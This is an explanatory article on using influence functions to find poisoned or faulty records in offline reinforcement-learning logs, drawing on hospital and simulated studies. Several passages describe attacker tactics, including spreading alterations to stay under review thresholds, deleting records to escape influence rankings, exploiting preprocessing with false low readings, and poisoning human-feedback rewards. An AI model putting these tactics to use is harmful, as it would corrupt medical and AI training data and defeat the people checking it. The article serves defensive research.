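# Detecting poisoned logged data in offline reinforcement learning with influence estimates

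## Offline reinforcement learning, poisoned logs and influence functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them. Usually the system acts, records the result and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns only from a fixed log of past experience that somebody else collected, and cannot try actions itself. This suits work where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) gives health care, autonomous driving and robotics as examples. However, anyone who can alter the log can alter what the system learns, and the system gathers no new experience that could contradict a false entry.

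Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training records. A log may be too long to read in full, so a reviewer looking for poisoned records needs a way to decide which to check first. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate how a fitted model would change if one record were removed. The reviewer can then start with the records whose removal would change the model most, though these may not be the poisoned ones.

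### What a log contains

An intensive care unit might keep hourly records of patients with low blood pressure. Each entry contains the patient's condition (the state), the treatment the staff gave (the action), the condition an hour later (the next state) and a score an analyst adds for how well the hour went (the reward). Such an entry is called a logged transition, and the entries for one patient's stay, in order, make up a trajectory.

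A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The doctors who produced the log followed one policy, and a hospital may want to know how well a different one would have done, such as one that starts a drug earlier. The value of a policy is the total reward expected from following it, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one hour later counts for 0.9 of its size and a reward two hours later for 0.81.

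The Q-function gives the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state x and following the policy from then on. A value model is a fitted approximation to it, and each logged transition can be used to check the fit. The model's prediction for the transition should equal the reward plus γ times the model's value for the next state. That sum is the target, and the gap between the prediction and the target is the temporal difference (TD) error. Suppose the model predicts 4 for giving the drug, the logged reward is 1, and the model values the next state at 5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the TD error is 1.5 in size. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a theoretical link between the size of this error and the model's sensitivity to the transition.

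Fitted Q-evaluation estimates a policy's value through a sequence of ordinary regressions, as described in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020). The first regression starts from a model that predicts zero everywhere, so it fits only the logged rewards. The second fits the reward plus γ times the first model's value for the next state, using the action the evaluated policy would take there. Each later regression uses the previous model in the same way, until the rounds cover the length of a patient's stay. A false reward at one hour therefore also affects the estimated value of earlier hours.

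### Who can alter a log, and what they can change

Developers often train on data from outside sources. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that anyone may share experience data openly and that developers use it to save money. The attacker is a malicious data provider or processor who makes slight changes to a few records to avoid notice. The attacker needs no knowledge of medicine or robotics, but the paper assumes they can train their own agent that approximates the victim's.

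Rewards are the most exposed part of a record. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that they often come from people. When a developer trains a language model on human feedback, the developer picks the prompts and outsiders supply the judgements, so a dishonest judge controls the rewards without changing the states. A developer may also use such feedback to train a reward model, which predicts the reward, and false judgements then distort that model first.

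*COPA* (2022), a paper on defences, finds that attackers in earlier work on false rewards have two aims. Some try to make the learner adopt a policy the attacker has chosen, and others try to make it do badly at its task.

An attacker with wider access can also change states and actions, or add and delete whole records. Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of poisoning, and the difference is important for detection. In transition-level poisoning, the attacker edits the log after collection, and only the edited transitions are false. Trajectory-level poisoning happens during collection, so a change can also affect what comes later in the trajectory. For example, if someone tampered with a blood-pressure monitor in an intensive care unit, staff might respond to the false reading by giving the wrong drug. Every later entry for that patient would accurately record the effects of that mistake,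 but would not exist without the attack. Liu and colleagues therefore count changed trajectories for trajectory-level poisoning and changed transitions for transition-level poisoning.

An edit made after logging may be easier to detect, at least if it changes a state. The next state in each record should match the starting state of the following record, and a careless attacker will break that match. Checking for this mismatch won't reveal a false reward.

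Some defences limit the effect of poisoned data without identifying it. Liu and colleagues add noise during training to limit how far a given number of changes to the data can shift the resulting policy. They report a guarantee that performance falls by no more than 50% with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for *COPA*. The false records stay in the log, so anyone who wants to clean the data or learn who tampered with it still has to identify them.

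A reviewer will also find records that look bad but have innocent causes. A reward of −9 among many rewards of 1 could come from an attacker, a clerk's slip or a broken sensor. It could also be accurate, because the patient collapsed in a rare reaction to the drug. The reviewer should correct a slip, but remove poison and search for more from the same source. The record of a rare reaction has to stay, since it may well be the most useful one in the file.

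### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions were used in statistics before machine learning. Hampel (1974) studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to see how small disturbances in the data affect it, in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*. Cook (1977) worked out how deleting a single observation changes a fitted line, in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, and Cook and Weisberg (1982) wrote a book on the subject, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. Most machine-learning researchers start from the version in Koh and Liang (2017), *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

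Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on record z, a measure of how badly the model fits it. Training on n records finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ). The quantity of interest is the removal effect, the change that follows when one deletes z and fits again. Measuring it directly for every record takes n separate refits, which is hopeless for a large log. So give z a little extra weight ε instead, and let θ̂(ε) be the parameters that minimise

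R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

At a minimum the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Now write Δ for the shift θ̂(ε) − θ̂ and expand the equation around the old parameters. The term ∇R(θ̂) vanishes, because θ̂ was a minimum to begin with. Products of ε and Δ are small enough to drop. What remains is

HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of R. It describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The parameters move by minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient of z's loss, per unit of extra weight on z.

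Removing a record z is the special case ε = −1/n, because each record has weight 1/n in the average loss. The estimated shift in θ̂ is then (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Usually nobody cares about the parameters themselves. They care about some attribution target f(θ), such as the value the model gives to one action or its loss on one test case. The chain rule carries the shift over:

estimated change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

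This number is the record's influence score for that target. The same record can have a large score for one target and a score near zero for another. Papers differ on the sign of the score. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of giving a record more weight, while Gottesman and colleagues define it as the effect of removing the record.

In the influence formula, the gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) tends to be large when the model fits record z badly. The inverse Hessian is large in directions that the other records barely constrain, so a record that pulls in such a direction moves the parameters more easily. A record needs some of both to score highly. One can compute the scores without writing out the inverse Hessian, by solving for the product of H⁻¹ and ∇f once per target. Each record then requires only its own gradient and a dot product.

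These results require the loss to have second derivatives. The fitted parameters must minimize the loss, and that minimum must be unique, which strict convexity ensures. The change must also be small, because the derivation describes an infinitesimal reweighting, while deletion is a finite one.

The estimates can be very accurate when the conditions hold. Koh and Liang fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to 55,000 images of handwritten digits, then removed each of the 500 most influential images in turn and refitted. The predicted changes in the loss on a test image closely matched the actual changes. Influence functions considerably overestimated the changes for a support vector machine, whose loss has a sharp corner. Replacing the corner with a smooth curve for the calculation raised the correlation with the true changes to 0.95. The loss of a deep network usually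 has many minima, and training often stops before reaching any of them.

The influence function derivation treats the loss on each record as a fixed function of θ. This is a problem for value models trained with fitted Q-evaluation, where the targets come from earlier fits, so removing one record changes the targets for the others. Gottesman and colleagues avoid this problem for simple value models by computing the effect of removal exactly.

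### Ten rewards, one of them altered

Suppose a log holds ten rewards for the same action in the same state, and the episode ends after each one. Nine of the rewards are 1. The tenth was also 1 until an attacker changed it to −9. The value model is a single number θ, and the loss on a reward r is ½(θ − r)².

The best fit is the mean, which is (9 − 9)/10 = 0. The attacker has made a good action look worthless.

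At θ = 0, the gradient of the altered record's loss is 0 − (−9) = 9, and the Hessian is 1. The estimated effect of deleting the record is therefore (1/10) × 9 = +0.9. The actual effect is +1.0, because the mean without the −9 is 1. The influence estimate has the right sign but is 10% too small.

The shortfall arises because the formula accounts for the loss of a record's pull on the fit but not for the loss of its share of the curvature. In linear models, dividing the estimate by one minus the record's leverage corrects this. Leverage measures how strongly a record determines the model's own prediction at that record. In a plain average of ten numbers, each number has a leverage of 0.1, so an estimate of 0.9 becomes 0.9/(1 − 0.1) = 1.0. The exact deletion formula that Cook gives for linear regression has the same divisor.

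Ten per cent does not matter much here, and the ranking would not change anyway because every record has the same leverage. In other data, leverage can vary. Cook considers four observations whose deletion moves a regression by the same distance, with leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Without the divisor, the estimated movements would be 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the true one. The four observations should tie, but the one with leverage 0.9, which most determines its own prediction, would rank last.

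Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, find that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing records when a model has about as many parameters as records or more, even in logistic regression. They propose a rescaled version that adds little computation, and they describe a simple class of poisoning attacks that would be detected with the rescaled version but missed with ordinary influence functions.

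An altered record can also distort the values of earlier states. In the small log, suppose an earlier state always leads to the state with the altered record, with no reward on the way and γ = 0.9. The earlier state's value should be 0.9, but after the attack it is 0. Removing the −9 restores both states' values, so the altered record has a large removal effect on the value of a state in which it never occurred.

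### Influential records and poisoned records

Each of the nine unaltered rewards in the example has an estimated removal effect of −0.1, and the altered reward's effect is nine times as large in magnitude. This difference does not establish that the reward was altered, because the calculation uses only its recorded value, −9. The estimate would be the same if the patient had really collapsed.

The attacker could have done the same harm less conspicuously by changing five of the ten rewards from 1 to −1, which again makes the mean 0. Every record then has an estimated removal effect of size 0.1, positive for the false records and negative for the honest ones. One can use these signs to identify the false records only if one already knows that the action is good, which is what the log is needed to find out.

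Cook's paper, which long predates concern about poisoned training data, shows that an influential record need not be wrong. Of his four equally influential observations, only two could be rejected as outliers in the quantity the regression predicts. He remarks that one would have to inspect the inputs of the other two to learn why they matter. He also analysed American employment figures from 1947 to 1962. The most influential year was 1951, which he notes was the first full year of the Korean conflict, and there was nothing wrong with the entry. The year that fitted worst, 1956, had much less influence, so a search for the worst fit would not have found the most influential record.

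Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients, using 127 features, to predict whether each would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of these had returned. Koh and Liang then deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving three returns among four children, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four remaining training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential records. The influence scores identified the group behind the error, but all four records were accurate. The error came from deleting the other 20, and an influence ranking cannot include records that are no longer in the data, which gives an attacker who deletes records an advantage over one who edits them.

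Results are more encouraging when the false records are individually wrong and a person can see the error. In another experiment, Koh and Liang flipped the labels on a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, so that spam was labeled legitimate and legitimate mail was labeled spam. They ranked the emails by each one's influence on its own loss and simulated a reviewer who worked down the list, correcting flipped labels. This repaired the data sooner than checking the emails with the highest training loss first or checking at random. It is fair evidence that influence can help a reviewer choose which records to check first. But the errors were random rather than chosen to escape notice. A reviewer can also tell whether an email is spam by reading it, but may have nothing to compare a reward in a treatment log with.

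Human review can fail even when the ranking puts the poisoned data at the top. Koh and Liang used their influence formula to attack a classifier of dogs and fish, making changes to training images that were too small to see. They ran a separate attack for each of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly. Altering one of the 1,800 training images flipped the model's prediction on 335 of these test images, and altering ten flipped all but one. A reviewer who checked an altered image would see an ordinary dog labeled "dog". Koh and Liang suggest that the change might still be detectable in the network's internal features, where it was far larger than in the pixels.

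An experiment in this area may test whether a record matters, whether its influence estimate is accurate, or whether it is poisoned. Refitting without the record shows whether it matters, and comparing the influence score with the measured removal effect shows whether the estimate is accurate. Neither measurement shows whether the record is poisoned, so a researcher who wants to test detection has to know in advance which records are false, usually from having planted them. Detection is then measured by precision, the share of flagged records that are poisoned, and the true positive rate, the share of poisoned records that the method flags. If an attacker altered eighty records and a method flags ten, eight of which are poisoned, its precision is 80% and its true positive rate is 10%.

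## Exact influence in simple value models: finding faulty hospital records

The estimated value of a policy can depend heavily on a few odd records. Gottesman and colleagues propose computing the removal effect of every logged transition and asking an expert whether the records with the largest effects are believable. They were looking for outliers, measurement errors and cases where something unrecorded influenced both treatment and outcome, not for attackers. Their method is still relevant to poisoning because, for some simple value models, it gives the removal effect without refitting and with little or no approximation. If the ranking in these models misses a false record, a poor influence estimate is unlikely to be the reason.

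The method measures how much deleting a transition changes the policy's estimated value. It averages this change over the starting states where the doctors did what the evaluated policy would have done, then divides the size of the average by the size of the estimate. A score of 0.05 means that deleting the transition moves the estimate by 5%.

### A chain of two states

Suppose state A always leads to state B with a reward of 0, and the episode ends after B. The log contains one record of A and four of B, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −7. The discount factor is 0.9. The value of B is the mean of its rewards, −1, and the value of A is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9.

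Without the −7, the value of B is 1 and the value of A is 0.9. The removal effect of that record is therefore +2 on B and +1.8 on A.

An ordinary influence function would miss the effect on A because it holds every target fixed. It would keep the target for A's record at −0.9, computed from the old value of B.

### Averages over similar records

The first of the two models is kernel-based. It estimates the value of an action in a given state by averaging the targets of neighbours, which are logged transitions that start from a similar state and action. With distinct treatments, such as different drug doses, only records of the same treatment count as neighbours.

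Deleting a transition can change a value directly, because the average loses one of its members. If the average covers N neighbours, it changes by

(average − deleted target) / (N − 1).

For B this is (−1 − (−7))/3 = 2.

The deletion can also change a value through later states. Some other record k may lead to a state whose value depends partly on the deleted record. The value of that next state changes by the same kind of fraction. Multiplied by γ, the change acts on the rest of the model exactly as a change in k's reward would. Gottesman and colleagues already have a matrix Φ from fitting the model, and its entry Φᵢₖ gives the effect of one extra unit of reward at record k on the value at record i. Write qᵢ for the value at record i, q′ₖ for the value at k's next state, Nᵢ and N′ₖ for the numbers of neighbours behind those values, and yⱼ for the deleted record's target. The whole effect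 on qᵢ is then

(qᵢ − yⱼ)/(Nᵢ − 1) + Σₖ γ Φᵢₖ (q′ₖ − yⱼ)/(N′ₖ − 1).

The first term applies only if the deleted record is a neighbour of i, and the sum covers only records that lead to the deleted record's neighbourhood. In the chain, only A's record leads to B, and an extra unit of reward on A's record raises A's value by one unit. The effect on A is 0.9 × 1 × 2 = 1.8. A state one step before A would change by 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62.

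If the deleted record was the only neighbour of k's next state, the model has nothing left to average and sets that value to zero. The change is then minus the old value, although the paper's formula for this case appears to lack the minus sign.

The paper describes its kernel formula as exact. That holds for the chain, but not when a path can return to the neighbourhood of the deleted record, because Φ still includes paths that ran through that record. Suppose a log has two records of a stable patient on the same treatment, one where the patient stays stable with a reward of 0 and one where the patient goes home with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the state's value is about 0.91. Deleting the second record removes the only reward in the log, so the value should fall to 0, but the formula predicts a fall of only 0.17. With fifty copies of each record, the prediction for deleting one discharge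 comes within about 1% of the true effect. The error is therefore largest for isolated records, which also tend to be the most influential.

### A single formula for linear models

A linear model describes each state and action by a list of numbers called features, and predicts the value as their weighted sum. Let f be the features of a logged state and action, and f′ those of the next state with the evaluated policy's action. If the episode ends, f′ is zero. With weights w, the signed TD error of a record is

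d = r + γ f′ᵀw − fᵀw.

Fitted Q-evaluation repeats its regression until the weights settle. At that point the TD errors, weighted by each feature, sum to zero over the log:

Σ f d = 0.

Writing g for f − γf′, this is the same as

C w = b, with C = Σ f gᵀ and b = Σ f r.

Now delete one record and let Δ be the change in the weights. The deletion takes f gᵀ out of C and f r out of b, so the new weights must satisfy

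(C − f gᵀ)(w + Δ) = b − f r.

Because C w = b and r − gᵀw = d, most of this cancels and leaves

C Δ = f (gᵀΔ − d).

The bracket is a single number, so Δ has to be some multiple of C⁻¹f. Substituting that multiple back into the equation gives

Δ = −C⁻¹ f d / (1 − h), where h = (f − γf′)ᵀ C⁻¹ f.

The effect on any particular value is the dot product of its features with Δ.

The numerator alone is the first-order estimate. It has the same form as the influence function, with C in place of the Hessian. C differs from the Hessian only in including γf′, which accounts for the change in other records' targets.

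To apply the formula to the chain, we give each state its own feature, so that its weight is its value. The TD error of the −7 record is −7 − (−1) = −6. The vector C⁻¹f has an entry of 0.25 for B and 0.225 for A, so the first-order estimates are 1.5 and 1.35. Here h is 0.25, and dividing by 1 − h = 0.75 gives the true effects, 2 and 1.8. For A's only record, h is 1, so the formula divides by zero. Without that record, the log has no data for estimating A's value.

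When γ is 0, later states have no effect and h becomes the ordinary leverage. The result is then Cook's formula for linear regression, which *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (2023) also derives.

When γ is above 0, h can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has one feature and five records, each with f = 1. Four records end the episode, and the fifth leads to a state with f′ = 2. At γ = 0.9, the fifth record has g = −0.8 and C is 4 − 0.8 = 3.2, so h is −0.25. The first-order estimate for this record is 25% too large, whereas in the chain it was 25% too small. First-order estimates can therefore be too large for some records and too small for others in the same log, which can distort a ranking based on them. Ranking records by TD error alone takes less compute, but it also leaves out C⁻¹f.

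Gottesman and colleagues reach their result through two updates to the inverse of C. The first removes the part that contains only f, and the second corrects for f′. Their notation appears to apply γ twice, since they include it in the next-state features and then multiply by it again. One update per transition is enough, and Mann, Penedones and colleagues (2016) had already used single updates in *Adaptive Lambda Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning*. They chose a setting of a closely related value model by leaving out each trajectory in turn and testing the model on it. Removing a trajectory's transitions one by one, with a single update each, reduced the computation for the whole procedure to about that of one ordinary fit. They left out whole trajectories because the transitions within a trajectory are correlated.

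The linear formula is exact for deleting one record, but the combined effect of several deletions is generally not the sum of their separate effects. If B's rewards were 1, 1, 1, −7 and −7, its value would be −2.2. Deleting one −7 would raise it by 1.2, and deleting the other would then raise it by a further 2, because each false record partly hides the effect of the other. The derivations in *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) show that in linear regression, deleting one record changes the leverages and removal effects of those that remain. A reviewer who removes a bad record should therefore recompute the ranking before removing another. Neural networks have no exact formula of this kind, so their influence scores are approximations.

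### Four simulated cancer logs

Having few neighbours makes a record influential only if the record also lies on a route the evaluated policy could take and leads to unusual returns. Gottesman and colleagues showed this in a simulated navigation task. They thinned out the records in two regions and repeated the experiment 200 times with new data. Transitions in the thinned region that led to rewards each had far more influence than transitions in a densely covered region. In the other thinned region, which led to no reward, influence was extremely low. A false record that the evaluated policy never reaches will also rank low, because it doesn't affect this estimate, though it might distort the estimate for another policy.

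They then used a simulator of tumour growth, with one treatment decision a month. The policy under evaluation gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then none until treatment ends at month 30. The simulated doctors mostly followed this policy but sometimes chose at random, with a deviation rate of 0.3. The simulator let the researchers compare each estimate with the policy's true value. They flagged any transition with an influence above 5%.

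In the first case, the log was large and patients responded predictably to treatment. The estimate was within 1% of the truth, and no transition crossed the threshold.

The second case had the same conditions but less data, and the estimate was off by 38%. The method flagged a highly influential sequence that reached a dead end, meaning that after its last transition the log had no similar record of the action the evaluated policy would take next. Gottesman and colleagues treat this as grounds to reject the evaluation without consulting an expert. Expert review cannot make an estimate reliable when it depends on a treatment no similar patient received, but the dead end does show what additional data would be needed.

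In the other two cases, patients responded with some randomness. With less randomness, the error was 8%, and the flagged transitions followed the course of a typical patient. With more randomness, the error was 23%, and the flagged transitions began near that course but left it sharply. Gottesman and colleagues argue that a clinician would accept the first set of transitions as typical but reject the second estimate because it relied on atypical patients. No clinician reviewed these simulated records. The atypical records had high influence but were accurate outputs of the simulator.

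### Why a whole sequence can rank highly

The dead-end case involved a run of transitions, and Gottesman and colleagues say such runs are common. Suppose one patient passes through several states that nobody else in the log visited and makes a remarkable recovery with a high reward. Deleting the final transition removes the reward from the estimate. Deleting an earlier one has the same effect because it cuts the link between the starting state and the reward. Every transition in the run can therefore be highly influential, and deleting any one of them can do as much as deleting them all.

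The researchers suggest showing the expert just one transition from such a run, to save time. This makes sense when the entire run is suspect, as it might be with an atypical patient. It is riskier when someone has altered only the final reward, because the earlier transitions are accurate but rank as highly as the false one. An expert who sees only one of those earlier transitions would find nothing wrong, so the expert would need to see the whole run to find a planted reward.

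### Rankings change with the estimator

Fitted Q-evaluation is not the only way to estimate a policy's value from a log. Importance sampling works with whole trajectories and needs no value model. It gives each trajectory a weight, which is the probability of its actions under the evaluated policy divided by their probability under the policy that produced the log. The standard estimate v is the average over N trajectories of weight times return, where the return is the trajectory's total discounted reward. Deleting a trajectory with weight ω and return G changes it by

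(v − ωG) / (N − 1).

A weighted version divides by the total weight W instead of by N, and the effect becomes

ω (v − G) / (W − ω).

These formulas can give very different results for the same trajectory. Suppose there are 101 trajectories, the standard and weighted estimates are both 5, and one trajectory has a return of 5 and a weight of 20. Deleting that trajectory changes the standard estimate by (5 − 100)/100 = −0.95, a fall of 19%. The deletion leaves the weighted estimate unchanged because the trajectory's return equals that estimate.

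Gottesman and colleagues compared three versions of importance sampling on the same cancer log. The third, a per-decision version, weights each reward by the actions up to that point. The five most influential trajectories differed between versions. They conclude that influence describes the interaction between a log and an estimator, not the log alone. Whether someone has altered a record does not depend on the estimator, so an influence ranking cannot measure tampering directly.

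### Six records from an intensive care unit

The hospital study used MIMIC-III, a public database of about 60,000 intensive care admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The researchers selected 1,733 stays in which patients probably had acutely low blood pressure. They used 346 of these to learn a policy and another 346 to evaluate it. The evaluation set contained 6,863 transitions.

Each state had 29 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatment. The 16 possible actions combined four levels of intravenous fluid with four levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward depended on the next blood pressure reading, rising from −1 at 40 mmHg to 0 at 65 mmHg, with an allowance for patients whose urine output was good. The policy recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar patient states in the other set of stays.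 The analysis used the kernel-based value model.

Only six transitions had an influence above 5%, fewer than one in a thousand, so a clinician could look at all of them. The paper discusses two in detail.

The first transition had an influence of 29%. It began with a large drop in blood pressure, yet the patient received no treatment. An intensive care specialist reviewed the surrounding hours and found that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and otherwise stable blood pressure. The specialist judged the low reading to be either a measurement error or a brief, unimportant dip. When the researchers replaced the reading with the patient's last normal value, 80 mmHg, and reran the analysis, the transition no longer crossed the threshold.

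The researchers prepared the data in a way that gave such a reading an unusually large effect. For most variables they used the latest measurement, but for blood pressure they used the lowest since the previous decision. They also added a decision point wherever blood pressure fell below 60 mmHg and there was no other decision within an hour. One false low reading could set the blood pressure for a state and even create an extra transition. An attacker who knew this could do more with a single low reading than with a high one.

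In the second transition, the patient's consciousness and blood pressure worsened suddenly, but the log showed no treatment until the following step. The specialist attributed this to a time-stamp error. After the researchers moved two fluid treatments back by one step, this transition also fell below the threshold.

Errors like these are common in hospital data. Clocks on different devices may disagree, and staff often enter times by hand. Goodwin, Eytan and colleagues (2022), in *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases*, cite a survey in which half of clinicians relied on wall clocks in emergencies and 46% used their own timepieces. de Andrade, Cavalcante and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of data quality issues in electronic health records*, reviewed 29 studies and found data faults throughout critical care records. The MIMIC-III study shows that influence can help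 a reviewer find honest mistakes, but nothing in it suggests that anyone had tampered with the log.

How well the method finds faulty records is harder to judge. The paper shows the other four flagged transitions, two of them from the same stay, but doesn't report whether they were faulty. The researchers also didn't know which of the remaining records were faulty, so the study provides no true positive rate. The reruns after correction confirm that the odd values caused the high influence, but they are weaker evidence that those values were errors, because replacing an outlier with a normal value usually lowers the transition's influence whether the original reading was wrong or right.

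### What the clinician added

The influence calculation could not distinguish a faulty blood pressure reading from a real emergency. The specialist recognized the faulty reading because other measurements contradicted it and because doctors rarely leave dangerously low blood pressure untreated. To help, the researchers displayed the hours before and after each flagged transition. An attacker who also altered the consciousness score and urine output to match the false reading would have removed much of this evidence.

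Other research suggests caution about relying on later human review. In *Artifacts annotations in anesthesia blood pressure data by man and machine* (Pasma, Wesselink and colleagues, 2020), trained assistants watched 88 operations and noted every disturbance to the blood pressure signal. Another person, with access to the full health record, then looked for false readings in the stored data. That reviewer marked only 38 of the 118 readings (32%) in which a disturbance had lasted more than half a minute, and 49 of the 349 (14%) with a disturbance of any length. The comparison is slightly unfair to the reviewer, because each stored reading was the median of a minute's measurements, so a short disturbance may have left no visible trace. The reviewer also had to search all the data, whereas the specialist in the MIMIC-III study had six records to consider. Still, a careful reviewer can easily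 miss a false reading that looks plausible in the stored data.

*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) proposes asking clinicians what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment and adding their answers to the log. This might help with dead ends, where the log lacks the action that the evaluated policy would take. But Mandyam and Tang (2024), in *CANDOR*, warn that imperfect answers can make the estimate worse than it would be without them. Judging whether a recorded event is believable is a more modest task, and the answer can be checked against the surrounding records.

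*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that this kind of analysis measures the sensitivity of an evaluation estimate, not of the learned system. In the hospital study, the recommended treatments came from one set of 346 stays and the ranking covered the other. Poison in the first set could therefore have changed the recommendations without appearing in the ranking.

Even within the evaluation set, a clean result would be weak evidence against an attack. Gottesman and colleagues say that an evaluation appears reliable when no transition's influence crosses the threshold, though they add that it could still fail in other ways. An attacker could keep each record's influence below the threshold by spreading the damage across many records. Suppose a log contains 100 records of the same action in the same state, each with a true reward of 1, and the episode ends after each. If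 an attacker changes 30 of the rewards to 0, the estimated value falls from 1 to 0.7. Deleting one altered record would raise the estimate by about 1%, and deleting an unaltered one would lower it by less than 0.5%. With a 5% threshold, the clinician would have nothing to review, although the estimate is 30% too low.

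## Whether corrupting highly ranked transitions does the most damage

An attacker who can alter only a few records needs to rank them, just as a reviewer does. If both rankings put the same records first, a reviewer could check those against their source before anyone trains on the log. Many tests on corrupted logs cannot show whether the rankings agree because they don't use a ranking. For example, *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) corrupted transitions chosen at random. Two other studies altered the highest-ranked records and compared the damage with that from altering randomly chosen ones.

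### Scoring an edit instead of a deletion

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, measured how far altered records can move a policy's estimated value. They assume an attacker who wants a hospital to reject a good policy or approve a bad one, and who knows the logged data, the policy under evaluation and the estimation method. They consider this level of knowledge realistic in health care, where developers often publish their models so that others can check them.

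Their influence score measures how fast the estimated value changes when someone edits a record but leaves it in the log, not the effect of removing the record. The two can differ greatly. In the earlier log of ten rewards, nine of them 1 and one −9, the estimated value is the mean reward, so raising any reward by 1 raises the value by 0.1. All ten records therefore have the same influence score, but deleting the −9 moves the mean nine times as far as deleting any other record.

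Similarly, in the study's linear value model, the formula that Lobo and colleagues derive for editing a reward doesn't contain the rewards. A reviewer who ranks a log with it gets the same order before and after an attacker changes the rewards. But Lobo and colleagues altered only states in their experiments, and the scores for state edits do depend on the logged rewards.

### Errors in five evaluation methods

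Lobo and colleagues attacked five methods of estimating a policy's value. Bellman residual minimization fits a linear value model by minimizing the squared TD errors, adjusting predictions and targets together. Three others are versions of importance sampling: weighted, per-decision, and a consistent per-decision version that divides by the total weight at each time step. The fifth, weighted doubly robust estimation, combines a value model with importance weights.

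All five tasks were simulated. One was the tumour simulator from the study by Gottesman and colleagues, and another modelled HIV patients with a choice of four treatments. The other three were Gridworld, where an agent moves towards a distant corner, Cartpole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart, and Mountain Car, where it drives a car out of a valley. The researchers used linear value models because calculating influence for larger nonlinear ones takes a lot of computation. For Cartpole and Mountain Car, they took the model's input features from a trained deep network.

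The table gives the percentage change in the estimated value after the attack. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over ten runs.

| Task | Bellman residual | Weighted importance sampling | Per-decision | Consistent per-decision | Weighted doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7 | 9–11 | 0.5–0.6 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV | 343–441 | 0–0.1 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.1–0.2 | 140–893 |
| Gridworld | 95–98 | 0 | 97–98 | 0 | 26–27 |
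| Cartpole | 0 | under 0.1 | 4.5–41 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | under 0.1 | 100 | 98–100 | 47–99 | under 0.1 |

The attacker could move a state by up to half the typical distance between two states in the log, which is a large limit for a change that is supposed to go unnoticed. The errors are also measured against the estimate from the unaltered log rather than the policy's true value, so an estimate that barely changed under attack could already have been wrong.

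The number of records the attacker altered to get these results is unclear. Lobo and colleagues report in their introduction that corrupting 3% to 5% of the observed states produced errors of more than 340% in HIV and 100% in Mountain Car. But their caption for these results gives the altered share as 1.0. They write 5% as 0.05 elsewhere, so 1.0 should mean every record. The conference version has the same value.

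A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that the caption is wrong and the introduction is right. With 5% of the HIV records altered, the error for Bellman residual minimization was 334% when the policy that produced the log acted at random 5% of the time, and 427% when it did so 25% of the time. The policy behind the main HIV log acted at random 10% of the time, so an error between 343% and 441% is about what one would expect from altering 5% of the records. However, the headline result applies only to the methods that use a value model. None of the importance sampling estimates moved by more than 2.4% in HIV.

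The weighted importance sampling estimate moved by less than 1% in four of the five tasks. Lobo and colleagues suggest that dividing by the total weight limits the importance of any one record. The estimate probably also moved little because the attack altered only states. Altered states can change the weights but not the logged rewards, and a weighted average must stay within the range of the returns it averages. A false reward would change a return directly, but the experiments did not test that.

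Mountain Car is the exception. There the weighted estimate moved by 100% and the consistent per-decision estimate by 47% to 99%, while Bellman residual minimization hardly moved. No single method resisted the corruption in every task.

The per-decision errors in Cartpole reach billions of percent because the method multiplies probabilities. The researchers kept the estimated probability of a logged action at or above 0.01, so each step can multiply a weight by up to 100, and five steps can multiply it by up to ten billion.

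### Ranked records against random ones

To test the ranking, Lobo and colleagues altered 5% of the records in each log, choosing either those with the highest influence scores or a random set. They averaged the results for random sets over 50 trials. They altered the records the same way in both cases, so any difference in the results should come from which records they chose.

Corrupting the highest-ranked records generally did more damage. In Cancer and HIV, though, Lobo and colleagues found very little difference, and they suspect that all the records in those logs had similar scores. How the attacker altered the records therefore contributed far more to the large error reported for HIV than which records were chosen, since random changes to random records had almost no effect. Protecting the top 5% of the HIV log would have helped a hospital very little, because an attacker could have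 done nearly as much harm by altering the rest.

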